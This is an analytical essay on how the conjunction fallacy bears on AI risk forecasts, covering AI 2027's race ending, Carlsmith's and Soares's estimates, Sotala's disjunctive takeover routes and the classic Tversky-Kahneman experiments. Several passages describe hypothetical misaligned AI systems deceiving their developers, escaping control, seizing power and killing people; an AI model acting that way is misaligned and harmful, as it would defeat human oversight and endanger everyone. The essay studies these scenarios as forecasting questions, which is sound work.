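Yudkowsky's two pieces of advice seem to conflict. Eight steps contain seven "ands", so applying his factor of four for each "and" would cut the probability by a factor of more than 16,000, which is the kind of result the multiple-stage fallacy produces. The two warnings are compatible if they apply to different situations. People may rate a story too high when they judge it as a whole, and too low when they multiply its steps on paper. But anyone who multiplies the steps and then applies the factor of four is correcting for an error that the multiplication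 has already removed.

### Disputes that come down to the estimates

A forecaster who says his estimates are conditional and multiplies them has made no formal mistake, because he is applying the chain rule. If his answer is wrong, at least one estimate is wrong, or his list of steps includes one that the event doesn't need.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten steps to transformative AI, which they defined roughly as systems that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each step conditional on the earlier ones and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%. Critics accused them of the multiple-stage fallacy.

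The more useful criticism concerned particular numbers. Assuming that someone had invented the necessary algorithms, the two authors gave a 40% chance that someone would find a way for AI to learn faster than humans, and a 16% chance that running the AI would cost less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human. Critics argued that these estimates were plausible only without that assumption, because companies with such algorithms would use them to speed up research on software and chips, and costs would fall quickly.

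This may be right, but it is a disagreement about technology. The critics couldn't know whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had forgotten the condition or were more pessimistic about costs. Raising the two disputed figures to 80% and 60% would increase the final estimate from 0.4% to 3%, which still leaves transformative AI by 2043 unlikely unless other estimates rise too.

One way to check whether someone is conditioning on the earlier steps is to ask for each estimate twice, once given those steps and once without them. If the two are always the same, he is treating the steps as independent, even if he calls the estimates conditional. Carlsmith's move from 40% to 35% is a small example of an estimate that passes this test.

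Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can show where two people disagree, as it did in Carlsmith's exchange with Nate Soares. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the institute where Yudkowsky wrote his warnings. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument with his own probabilities.

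| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Dangerous systems take power on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

Soares thought that even 77% was a little low, partly because he probably hadn't corrected enough for the multiple-stage fallacy. That fallacy can't explain much of the gap between the two men, because reluctance to sound certain might turn 97% into 90% but would hardly turn 95% into 20%.

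Soares and Carlsmith differed most over the third premise. Soares expected that an advanced AI could gain the ability to wipe out humanity in an afternoon, for instance with tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. He thought the main obstacle to building such machines was the quality of thinking required. Carlsmith replied that these stories became harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. He also asked how Soares's estimate would change if progress was slower and other AI systems were defending the world.

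Part of the gap may come from the wording. Soares preferred his own idea of a dangerous system to Carlsmith's definition, so their numbers may not be for exactly the same premises.

### What happens when steps come true or fail

A story's probability should change as some of its steps happen. The version with 5% for the first of eight steps and 80% for each later one starts at about 1%. If the first step happens, its probability rises to 21%, because only the seven likely steps remain. Under Marcus's assumptions, the same event raises the probability only to about 1 in 1.3 billion.

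Reading a story as a strict conjunction, so that one failed step reduces its probability to zero, can be too harsh. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right, though the praise isn't neutral, because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write AI 2027. The post also lists several errors. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half before the forecast date, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had expected. The strict reading would have given the forecast a probability of zero by the end of 2022, when much of it was still a good guide.

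In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended working out specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. He and Marcus therefore agree that the complete story will probably not happen, but they disagree about how improbable it is and whether it was worth writing.

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025, they compared how fast each measure had moved with its pace in the story, then averaged the results. A late event therefore counted as slow progress and didn't make the whole forecast wrong. They grouped the predictions by category before averaging, which gave 65% of the story's pace. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but they thought computing power would then count for too much, because seven of the fifteen predictions concern it.

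The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months later than in the story. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems, was much slower than forecast. The story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score Lifland and Kokotajlo found was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.1.

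*Checking in on AI-2027* judged the same prediction more favorably. It gives Opus 4.1's score as 80% and describes the 82% that a newer Anthropic model reached in September as remarkably close. By the 80% score, Opus 4.1 had made about three fifths of the predicted gain, but by the other, lower score it had made only about a fifth. People can therefore disagree about whether a prediction came true even when it includes a number and a date.

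In August 2026 the same two forecasters and a colleague published a newer grading in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. They put the pace at 70–90% of the story's. They calculated that AI would reach their "automated coder" milestone in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. An AI reaches this milestone when the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

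Marcus had singled out the first long shot, AI that is great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and thought its chance was small. Whether it came true depends on how much help counts as "great". In February Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of research. By August Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programming at the leading companies about twice as fast. He also cited a study by METR that found a speedup of only 4–20%, although METR suspected that its figures were too low.

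A single measure of pace leaves out misses that change later events in the story. The story has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the top American companies were within about two months of one another. If that continues, a committee vote about one company's AI would decide much less than in the race ending, because a rival could soon face the same choice. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also lists another miss, the story's prediction that China would have merged its AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power by mid-2026. Without that effort, China is less likely to have the powerful AI that the secret bargain requires.

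Another missed prediction may make a later step more likely. In the story, OpenBrain can by now protect itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. According to the August grading, Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against AI agents, though their model files might be better protected. If the files aren't, the theft of a model in early 2027 would be easier than in the story.

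## What remains when one story is discounted

Under the conjunction rule, a detailed story can't be more probable than a general claim it implies, so any probability given to the story is a minimum for the claim. A reader who gives the race ending of AI 2027 a 2% chance has to give "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" at least 2%.

But a tiny probability for the story doesn't set an upper limit on the probability of the bare claim. Someone who accepts Marcus's 4 in 100 billion for the race ending can consistently put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% or at 50%. How probable the bare claim remains after a critic discounts a story depends on what other routes to catastrophe there are, and on whether the critic's reasons count against those routes too.

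### Taking one story out of the total

Suppose a forecaster has three mutually exclusive stories of AI catastrophe and gives each a 2% chance. He adds 6% for routes that nobody has described. His total is 12%, so 12 out of 100 equally likely futures contain a catastrophe.

A critic now proves that the first story can't happen. That rules out two futures, leaving 98, of which 10 contain a catastrophe. The forecaster's new estimate is 10/98, or 10.2%. If the critic disproves all three stories, 6 of the remaining 94 futures, or 6.4%, contain a catastrophe.

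These figures hold if the critic has shown only that the stories are false. If his reasons show just that the first catastrophe would come in 2031 instead of 2030, the two futures belong to a neighbouring story and the total is still 12%. If his reasons also count against the other routes, the total should fall below 10.2%.

The three stories add up to 6% only because they exclude one another. If they could overlap, adding their probabilities could count some futures more than once. From three stories at 2% each, we could then conclude only that the bare claim has at least a 2% chance, since the same 2% of futures might fit all three.

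The 6% for undescribed routes is the hardest part to defend, because nobody can examine an undescribed route. A forecaster could keep that figure however many stories his critics refuted. If he chose 6% because the three known stories seemed sound and he expected to find others like them, he should lower it when critics refute all three. Setting it to zero would also be a mistake, because he would be claiming that his list is complete.

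### Arguments that catastrophe has many routes

Several writers have argued that catastrophe is a disjunction of many possible stories, so discounting one makes little difference. Yudkowsky argued this about human extinction, including from causes nobody had foreseen. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers avoid summing up with "this or that or the other could have occurred" and prefer a single connected account, although Dawes thought disjunctions much more probable than conjunctions.

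Dawes's comparison is correct when both claims have the same parts, since "A or B" is at least as probable as "A and B". It can fail when the parts differ. For example, the chance that two independent events both happen is 81% if each has a 90% chance, which is higher than the roughly 2% chance that at least one of two independent 1% events happens.

Yudkowsky's disjunction also ranged over every kind of disaster, so it doesn't show that AI catastrophe in particular has many routes. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argued for that narrower claim. He was answering critics who said that the case for AI risk needs a whole series of events to happen one after another. Sotala listed four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

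- Computing power gets far ahead of software, so that the first program for general intelligence can run in thousands or millions of copies at once.
- AI systems design faster hardware, which lets them design the next generation sooner.
- AI systems design more intelligent AI systems, which do the same in turn.
- People hand over more and more of society's work to machines, until AI controls large parts of it.

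Sotala stressed that one route could lead into another, so their probabilities can't simply be added. If each of four routes had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 20% if no two could happen together, about 18.5% if they were independent, and 5% if they always happened together.

He developed the argument in a book chapter. In a 2018 summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he conceded that critics were right to find burdensome details in the usual scenario, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He then offered alternatives. An AI might need only one dangerous skill, such as biological warfare or manipulating people. Its makers might release it on purpose, for profit or because they trusted it. Or it might officially only advise a company, but the managers would no longer dare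 to ignore it.

In one of the resulting scenarios, several weak AI systems turn on humanity with little hope of success, because each expects a stronger rival to move first if it waits. People contain them, but only after terrible damage. This would count as a catastrophe by Sotala's definition, which requires at least ten million deaths, but not as a takeover. Some of the routes he adds therefore make catastrophe more probable, which is a broader claim than the one critics of takeover stories were attacking.

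His scheme also contains an "and", because an AI needs both a source of dangerous capability and a way to act on its own. Each can arise by several routes. Suppose each has three independent routes, and each route has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one route is then about 66% for capability and the same for autonomy, so the chance of both is 43%. Blocking one route to autonomy lowers that to about 34%. Blocking all three lowers it to zero, however many routes to capability remain. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models as simplifications, since a real disaster might need two conditions together or a third by itself.

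In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares complained that people took him to be predicting a long series of unlucky events. He argued that humanity needs many things to go right in order to survive, so failure at any one of them could lead to ruin, and he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Researchers would have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe. The organisation that built the first such AI would have to notice warning signs, tell real solutions from fake ones and keep its methods from leaking. The rest of the world would have to give that organisation enough time.

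If survival requires A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them leads to ruin. Soares is therefore estimating the chance of survival by multiplying probabilities, and the estimate is open to the same doubts as Marcus's eight lottery tickets about whether the conditions are independent.

Soares raised this objection himself. He agreed that the requirements were correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. He also agreed that adding requirements couldn't push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence, and that a very good technical solution might make some of the others unnecessary. His figure of over 90% thus depends much less on the length of his list than on his low opinion of human institutions. His main evidence for that opinion was the American government's response to COVID-19.

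### When the routes share a premise

A long list of routes to catastrophe doesn't make catastrophe likely if every route depends on the same doubtful premise. If that premise has a 10% chance of being true, the routes' combined probability can't exceed 10%, however many there are.

A commenter called titotal found such a premise in Soares's argument. titotal wrote that Soares had treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and that this was "not even stated as a premise". The objection seems right about the structure of the argument, because ruin requires both that something on Soares's list goes wrong and that the resulting AI is able to win.

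Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, replied with reasons for accepting the premise. One was the speed of progress in the board game Go, where only a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. He admitted that this didn't prove anything about sciences that depend on physical data, but he thought it was a strong hint. The hint seems fairly weak, because a program can play millions of games of Go against itself but can't practice defeating humanity that way.

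Disproving a premise that several stories share can lower the forecaster's 12% estimate much more than disproving one story. Suppose that his three stories, and half of the 6% for undescribed routes, require an AI that can overpower humanity in a sudden attack, and that such an AI exists in 30 of the 100 futures. If a critic shows that such an AI is impossible, 70 futures remain and 3 of them contain a catastrophe. The estimate falls to 4.3%, compared with 10.2% when the critic disproved a single story.

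Some routes to catastrophe don't require a sudden takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions build up until society can no longer recover. The gradual transfer of work to machines that Sotala describes doesn't require a sudden attack either. Someone who thinks a sudden takeover is impossible still has to consider these routes and judge each on its own evidence, since a route can avoid the doubtful premise and still be unlikely.

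Marcus's best complaint about AI 2027 is therefore that it gives no mechanism for each new AI system, rather than his remark about Linda. If he is right that nobody has a credible account of such rapid progress, his objection counts against every story that depends on that progress, including those with no secret bargain or biological weapon.

### What the author of a story claims

A reader needs to know what the author of a story meant to claim before discounting it. The author may have been forecasting every step, describing the most likely course of events, or illustrating a general danger. The conjunction rule applies to whatever the author claimed, which may be very little if the story was meant as an illustration.

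AI 2027 doesn't quite fit any of these descriptions. The AI Futures Project called it "our best guess" and compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go. Lifland told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that the team had tried to give the most likely answer on the main points: when the AI systems would arrive, whether they would be misaligned (have goals their makers didn't intend), and how involved the government would get. The team then had to fill in details it considered unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems have in the story.

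Even the deaths in the race ending are less central than they look. By Lifland's account, humanity has lost control by the end of 2027, and the killing happens in 2030. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. A reader who finds the biological weapons far-fetched has reason to doubt the killing, but that doubt hardly affects the claim that people lose control.

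The "most likely" version of events can be much less likely than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and less in each later year. His most likely year is 2027, but he thinks it is 80% likely not to arrive then. His median, the date by which he thinks it is 50% likely to have arrived, is in 2030.

When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that one possible future in five would move faster. Several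 newspapers later compared the old most likely year with the team's new medians, which made the change in the team's forecasts look larger than it was.

Choosing the likeliest outcome at every step makes a story faster still. Suppose four steps must follow one another, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking a year and a 20% chance of taking two years. On the most likely path, every step takes 6 months and the total is 2 years. This path has a 1 in 16 chance and is also the fastest possible. The median total is 3½ years, because a delay can add up to 18 months to a step but no step can take less than 6 months.

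The same method leaves out surprises. In Lifland's example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who writes down the likeliest version of each month will never include such an event, although the chance of at least one in five years is 84%. The team therefore put in some strange events, and Lifland thought it should probably have included more. A reader can reject a particular surprise as improbable and still expect some surprises.

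Other authors don't offer their stories as forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive" and meant to help governments prepare by showing plausible paths. A commenter on *Burdensome Details* at Overcoming Bias thought most detailed stories of the future mean "something like this will happen". The example given was *Frankenstein*, which has almost no chance of coming true as written but conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than a general statement would. The commenter also warned that some people will mistake the invented details for the claim.

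This defence is reasonable, but an author who means "something like this" should be able to say what would count, or no future could prove him wrong. He also can't treat his details as predictions when they come true and as illustrations when they don't. AI 2027 has less excuse than most for switching between the two, because its stated aim was predictive accuracy and its authors have graded their own results.

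### Reassurances with five parts

The same arithmetic applies to claims that things will go well. If the five conditions in Yudkowsky's example of such a claim are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Five safeguards protect very well if any one of them is enough, because all five must fail before anything goes wrong. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The table also gives the lowest and highest values possible if the safeguards depend on one another.

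| Five safeguards, each with a 90% chance of working | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must work | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| Any one is enough | 90% | 99.999% | 100% |

If five safeguards tend to fail together, all five are more likely to work, because their failures are concentrated in fewer possible futures. But they are also less useful as backups for each other. If one software fault would disable all five and has a 5% chance of occurring, the protection can't work more than 95% of the time.

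Anyone who hears a list of reasons for calm should therefore ask whether each item is a requirement or a backup. "Developers will notice the deception, and governments will step in" could mean either. If both must happen for a good outcome, adding the second item makes the reassurance less probable. If governments would step in only where developers had failed, the second item makes a good outcome more probable.

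Yudkowsky's imagined expert expects a UN commission to keep nanotechnology from spreading, a prediction that depends on requirements being met. The expert also assumes that the arrangement will last indefinitely, which adds a requirement every year. A safeguard with a 99% chance of surviving each year has only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

AI 2027 has a related difficulty with its hopeful ending. Lifland, a co-author, said the team had tried to write one in which humanity could survive even if making AI safe took more than a few months, but they couldn't find a version that seemed realistic. In the published slowdown ending, the company has little time to test its safer system, which happens to work. The team's failure to find a realistic alternative is some evidence that safety is hard to achieve, though it may also reflect the limits of what a few people could imagine.

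Discounting one story, whether hopeful or alarming, doesn't settle how likely its outcome is. If one hopeful story is discounted, things might still go well because AI progress stalls, because making AI safe turns out to be easy, or because an early accident frightens governments into acting. Both catastrophe and its absence can come about in many ways, so calling either one a disjunction doesn't make it likely, and someone still has to estimate the combined probability of its routes.

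### Broad and narrow protection

A defence against attack from any source is useful whenever a defence against China would be, and in other cases too. The broad defence is therefore at least as likely to be needed, just as someone is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller. Yudkowsky used this reasoning to compare diplomacy with China and a general defence against nanotechnological attack. He thought that measures to make humanity harder to wipe out by any means, such as settling space, would be more valuable still.

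If a broad defence against any attacker and a narrow one against China cost the same and work equally well, the broad one is the better purchase. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an attack by China and a separate 2% chance of an attack by someone else. A narrow defence that stops 80% of Chinese attacks lowers the overall danger by 2.4 percentage points, while a broad defence that stops 40% of all attacks lowers it by only 2 points. With these chances of attack and equal costs, the broad defence is the better choice only if it is more than three fifths as effective as the narrow one.

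Diplomacy and engineering may differ widely in cost and effectiveness. Someone who would pay more for the diplomacy may doubt that the engineers could build a defence that works, so his preference doesn't necessarily show confusion about probability.

Bruce Schneier's complaint about "movie-plot" terrorism has the same structure. Yudkowsky reported that Schneier made it both before and after Hurricane Katrina. Schneier's argument for emergency services is good for disasters that leave most people alive. It is weaker for the race ending of AI 2027, where almost nobody would be left to rescue, so protection would have to work beforehand.

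Some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful AI models to governments and other trusted users. That might keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but it could also help a small group gain too much power, and preventing that might mean spreading AI more widely. Because the restriction would do harm in some futures, it isn't the broad defence the argument needs, however many threats its supporters list. Working through several detailed stories is one way to find those futures before choosing a policy, even if none of the stories is likely to come true.

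## What the original experiments measured

The conjunction rule can show that a detailed story is less probable than the bare claim, but not that readers overestimate its probability. Critics rely on experiments to support the second point. In the best-known result, 85% of students ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", but most people who read AI 2027 are in a different situation from those students.

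### Judging both claims or only one

In a within-subject design, the same person judges a conjunction and one of its parts, as in the version of the Linda problem that shows both statements. Only this design can show that a particular person committed the conjunction fallacy.

In a between-groups design, one group judges the conjunction and another judges the part. The experimenter compares the two averages to look for a conjunction effect.

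The 85% figure is relevant to a forecaster who estimates the probability of both the detailed story and the bare claim. Someone who has read the race ending of AI 2027 but never estimated the bare claim hasn't compared the two. The warning that detail makes a story seem likelier applies to him only if the conjunction effect occurs without such a comparison.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the Linda problem both with students who saw the two key statements together and with students who saw them separately. When 88 undergraduates ranked the full list of eight statements, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The average ranks were 4.1 and 6.2, where 1 means most probable. In the second design, they removed either the conjunction or its two parts from the list, so that no student saw both. Collins (2019), in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes Yudkowsky's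 account of the results for 86 students, in which the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4. The effect therefore appeared even when students could not compare the two statements.

The same account describes this effect in 103 internists, who ranked patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely causes partial paralysis. Each doctor's list included paralysis alone, paralysis with shortness of breath, or both options. Across several such problems, doctors who saw only one version gave the pair an average rank of 2.8 and the rare symptom alone 4.3, with lower ranks meaning more likely. Doctors who saw both ranked the pair as more likely 91% of the time on average.

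Ranks show which items people judged more probable, but not by how much. A rank of 3.3 instead of 4.4 could reflect a large difference in probability or a tiny one, depending on how close in probability the other items on the list seemed.

Separate groups can also use a scale differently. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed this by asking one group to rate how large the number 9 is and another to rate 221. The group rating 9 gave higher ratings, presumably because people compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with other three-digit ones. Percentages are less prone to this problem than ranks, because 5% means the same thing whatever else is on the page.

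Even with percentages, a difference between groups doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. The people who saw the conjunction may have been too credulous, or the people who saw the bare claim may have overlooked a way for it to come true. To help separate these explanations, a third group could read the detailed claim and then estimate the probability of the bare one. If their estimates were at least as high as those the first group gave for the conjunction, the detail would have changed what people believed without making their beliefs inconsistent. It would still be unclear whether the detail had informed or misled them.

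### Forecasts for 1983

Two forecasting studies in the 1983 paper come closest to the experience of reading an AI story. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia about events that might happen the following year. Some estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the probability of a California earthquake that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. Any flood that fits the second description also fits the first.

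The two psychologists then questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, held in Istanbul that July. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations between the two superpowers. Participants also estimated the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption, either alone or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

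| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Average with the added event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people (added: California earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (added: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (added: oil prices rise sharply) | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high estimates. In all three cases, the group that saw more detail gave the higher average, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance. This is direct evidence that a detailed forecast can seem more probable than a bare one, even to professionals who see only one of the two.

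The effect was also fairly small. Adding the earthquake raised the students' average estimate by less than one percentage point, and adding the invasion of Poland raised the forecasters' average by a third of a percentage point. If a reader gave a bare claim 10%, he would give the detailed version 14% at the ratio from the flood question and 34% at the ratio from the Poland question. The experiments give no reason to choose either figure for a story about AI.

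In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advised cutting a forecast by at least a factor of four for an "and". Of the three results, only the Poland one comes near this figure. Dividing by 3.4 would make the detailed forecast equal to the bare one, and the detailed forecast should be lower than that, so "at least" is fair for that question. But applying the same factor to the flood or oil question would correct for a much larger effect than Tversky and Kahneman found.

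The average ratio of 3.4 is less precise than it looks because people chose from nine options, the lowest of which were "less than 0.01%", 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. Moving up one option from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies an estimate by five, so a ratio of 3.4 is less than one step at that end of the scale.

### A bet on a mostly green die

Tversky and Kahneman also tested the rule without descriptions of people or forecasts. They told students to imagine a die with four green faces and two red ones, which someone would roll 20 times. Each student picked one of three sequences of greens (G) and reds (R) and would win $25 if it appeared anywhere in consecutive rolls:

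- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

The second sequence is the first with an extra G in front, so it can't appear unless the first one does. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the second. It has a larger share of greens, so it looks more like the result of rolling a mostly green die.

The chance of green on any roll is 2/3 and the chance of red is 1/3. Starting from a fixed roll, the probabilities of the first two sequences are:

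P(RGRRR) = (2/3) × (1/3)⁴ = 2/243 ≈ 0.82%

P(GRGRRR) = (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴ = 4/729 ≈ 0.55%

The extra green in the second sequence multiplies its probability by 2/3. Over all 20 rolls, the first sequence has about a 12.5% chance of appearing at least once, and the second about 8.1%. A bet on the first was therefore worth about $3.12 on average, and a bet on the second about $2.02.

This is good evidence that people can break the conjunction rule even when they have a reason to get the answer right. The students only had to pick the bet they wanted, so they didn't have to interpret the word "probable". But they all saw the three sequences together, so the result applies to people comparing claims. It doesn't measure how much added detail raises the estimate of someone who sees only one claim.

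The dice experiment suggests that people may miss that one outcome contains another unless someone points it out. Participants saw the second bet written as GRGRRR, not as "a green, and then RGRRR". Someone who reads a long AI scenario one week and a survey question about AI catastrophe the next may likewise not notice that the scenario is one way the catastrophe could happen.

### Seven draws from a bag

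The fifth of the seven warnings is that people overestimate the probability that all of several events will happen and underestimate the probability that at least one will. Yudkowsky cited a 1974 review by Tversky and Kahneman for this, and his example of seven events matches an experiment described in that review. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had reported that experiment in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973).

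Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag, with each marble returned before the next draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row, which had a 48% chance of winning, to betting on the single draw. Most also preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven tries, which had a 52% chance. Both times, the majority chose the bet that was less likely to win. The two percentages add up to 100% because drawing no red in seven tries from the last bag is exactly as likely as drawing seven reds from the first.

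Tversky and Kahneman explained the choices by anchoring, in which people start from a given number and adjust too little. Someone who starts from 90% overestimates the chance of seven successes, and someone who starts from 10% underestimates the chance of at least one.

The experiment shows the direction of the mistake but very little about its size. A person who put the chance of seven reds at 51% would have made the same choice as one who put it at 80%. Choosing wrongly also lowered the chance of winning by only two percentage points in each case.

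People can make this mistake without breaking the conjunction rule. Suppose someone guesses that seven independent events, each 90% likely, have a 60% chance of all happening. The correct figure is about 48%, so the guess is 12 points too high, but it follows the rule because it is below 90%. The fifth warning could therefore be right even if nobody committed the conjunction fallacy, and evidence from the Linda problem neither supports nor undermines it.

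Bar-Hillel's experiment is harder to apply to AI stories. Her subjects knew the chance of red on every draw, and returning the marble made the draws independent. A reader of AI 2027 gets no such figures for the committee vote or the secret bargain. He may judge the ending as a whole without assigning a probability to each step, so he may have no 90% to start from. The experiment fits better where a writer lists separate probabilities and leaves the reader to combine them by feel. A reader told that there are seven independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, might well guess that the overall chance is 30% when it is 52%.

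### Insurance for the flight home

Yudkowsky's evidence about spending on narrow dangers comes from *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993). By his account, separate groups of students bound for Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights in both directions and $7.44 for the complete trip. Each policy covers everything the previous one does, and more. If the payouts are the same, a student willing to pay $17.19 for the flight home should be willing to pay at least that much for the complete trip. But the average for the complete trip was less than half the average for the flight home.

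Each group of students considered only one policy, so they were in much the same position as someone who reads a single AI story. All three policies covered terrorism, so the word "terrorism" can't explain the difference by itself. Perhaps a hijacked flight home is easier to picture than an unspecified attack during a trip. Special dread of hijackings wouldn't justify a lower price for the widest policy, since it covers the flight home too.

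However, a price for insurance isn't an estimate of probability. The students asked about the complete trip may have named a price near the usual cost of travel insurance, while a policy for one flight has no familiar price. Johnson and colleagues also stated that the choices were hypothetical, but they argued from examples in insurance markets that people make the same errors with real money.

The study supports the claim that people may undervalue broad protection when they consider it on its own. It gives much weaker support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people would pay more for diplomacy with China than for a general defence against nanotechnological attack. Diplomacy and a general defence are different measures with different chances of success, whereas the three insurance policies differed only in how much they covered.

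### How often people make the error

Later experiments often found error rates well below the 85% of the original Linda problem. The rate typically falls to between 20% and 40% when experimenters reword the question to ask how many people out of 100 fit each description, according to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012).

*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) compared judgements about people with judgements about games of chance. In the games, a single player won by drawing a chip of a particular colour from a bag. A team of two won only if both members drew that colour. One team member always had the same mix of chips as the single player, so the team could never be more likely to win. Psychology students rated each side's chance of winning from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted an error when a student rated the team higher.

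| Single player's chance of drawing the colour | Chance that both team members draw it | Errors, study 1 (82 students) | Errors, study 2 (130 students) | Errors, study 3 (76 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19% | 20% | 31% | 28% |
| 75% | 56% | 27% | 42% | 42% |
| 25% | 6% | 31% | 43% | 43% |
| 25% | 19% | 60% | 55% | 72% |

The students made the most errors in the last row, where the single player had a poor chance and one team member had a good one. Marshall and Meins took this as a sign that one member's good chance makes the whole team look likely to win, much as "feminist" makes the description of Linda look right.

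The errors were also most common where the two sides were closest. The single player's advantage was only 6 percentage points in the last row, compared with 56 in the first row, where errors were rarest. If forecasts followed the same pattern, people would seldom rate a very long story as more likely than its bare claim, because the true gap between their probabilities would usually be large. But a story doesn't show how large that gap is, as a bag of chips does.

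Judgements about people varied more. Marshall and Meins used Linda, Bill (a dull man who might play jazz) and a newer character called Ollie. They counted an error whenever a student rated the conjunction above at least one of its parts.

- In the first study, 22–37% of students made the error, depending on the character.
- In the second, which added a fourth character called Ashleigh, 40–49% did.
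- In the third, 67–74% did.

For Linda alone the rates were 37%, 45% and 67%. All the students were psychology undergraduates at the same university and used the same method to rate the statements, and the researchers could not explain why the rates varied. A critic who quotes 85% or a defender who quotes 22% is picking one result from a very wide range.

The second study also asked students to make the same judgements when they knew only the characters' names. Only 13–21% made the error at that stage. After reading the descriptions, the same students made it about two to three times as often. Some people evidently get the ordering wrong even without a stereotype to mislead them, but a fitting description leads many more to do so.

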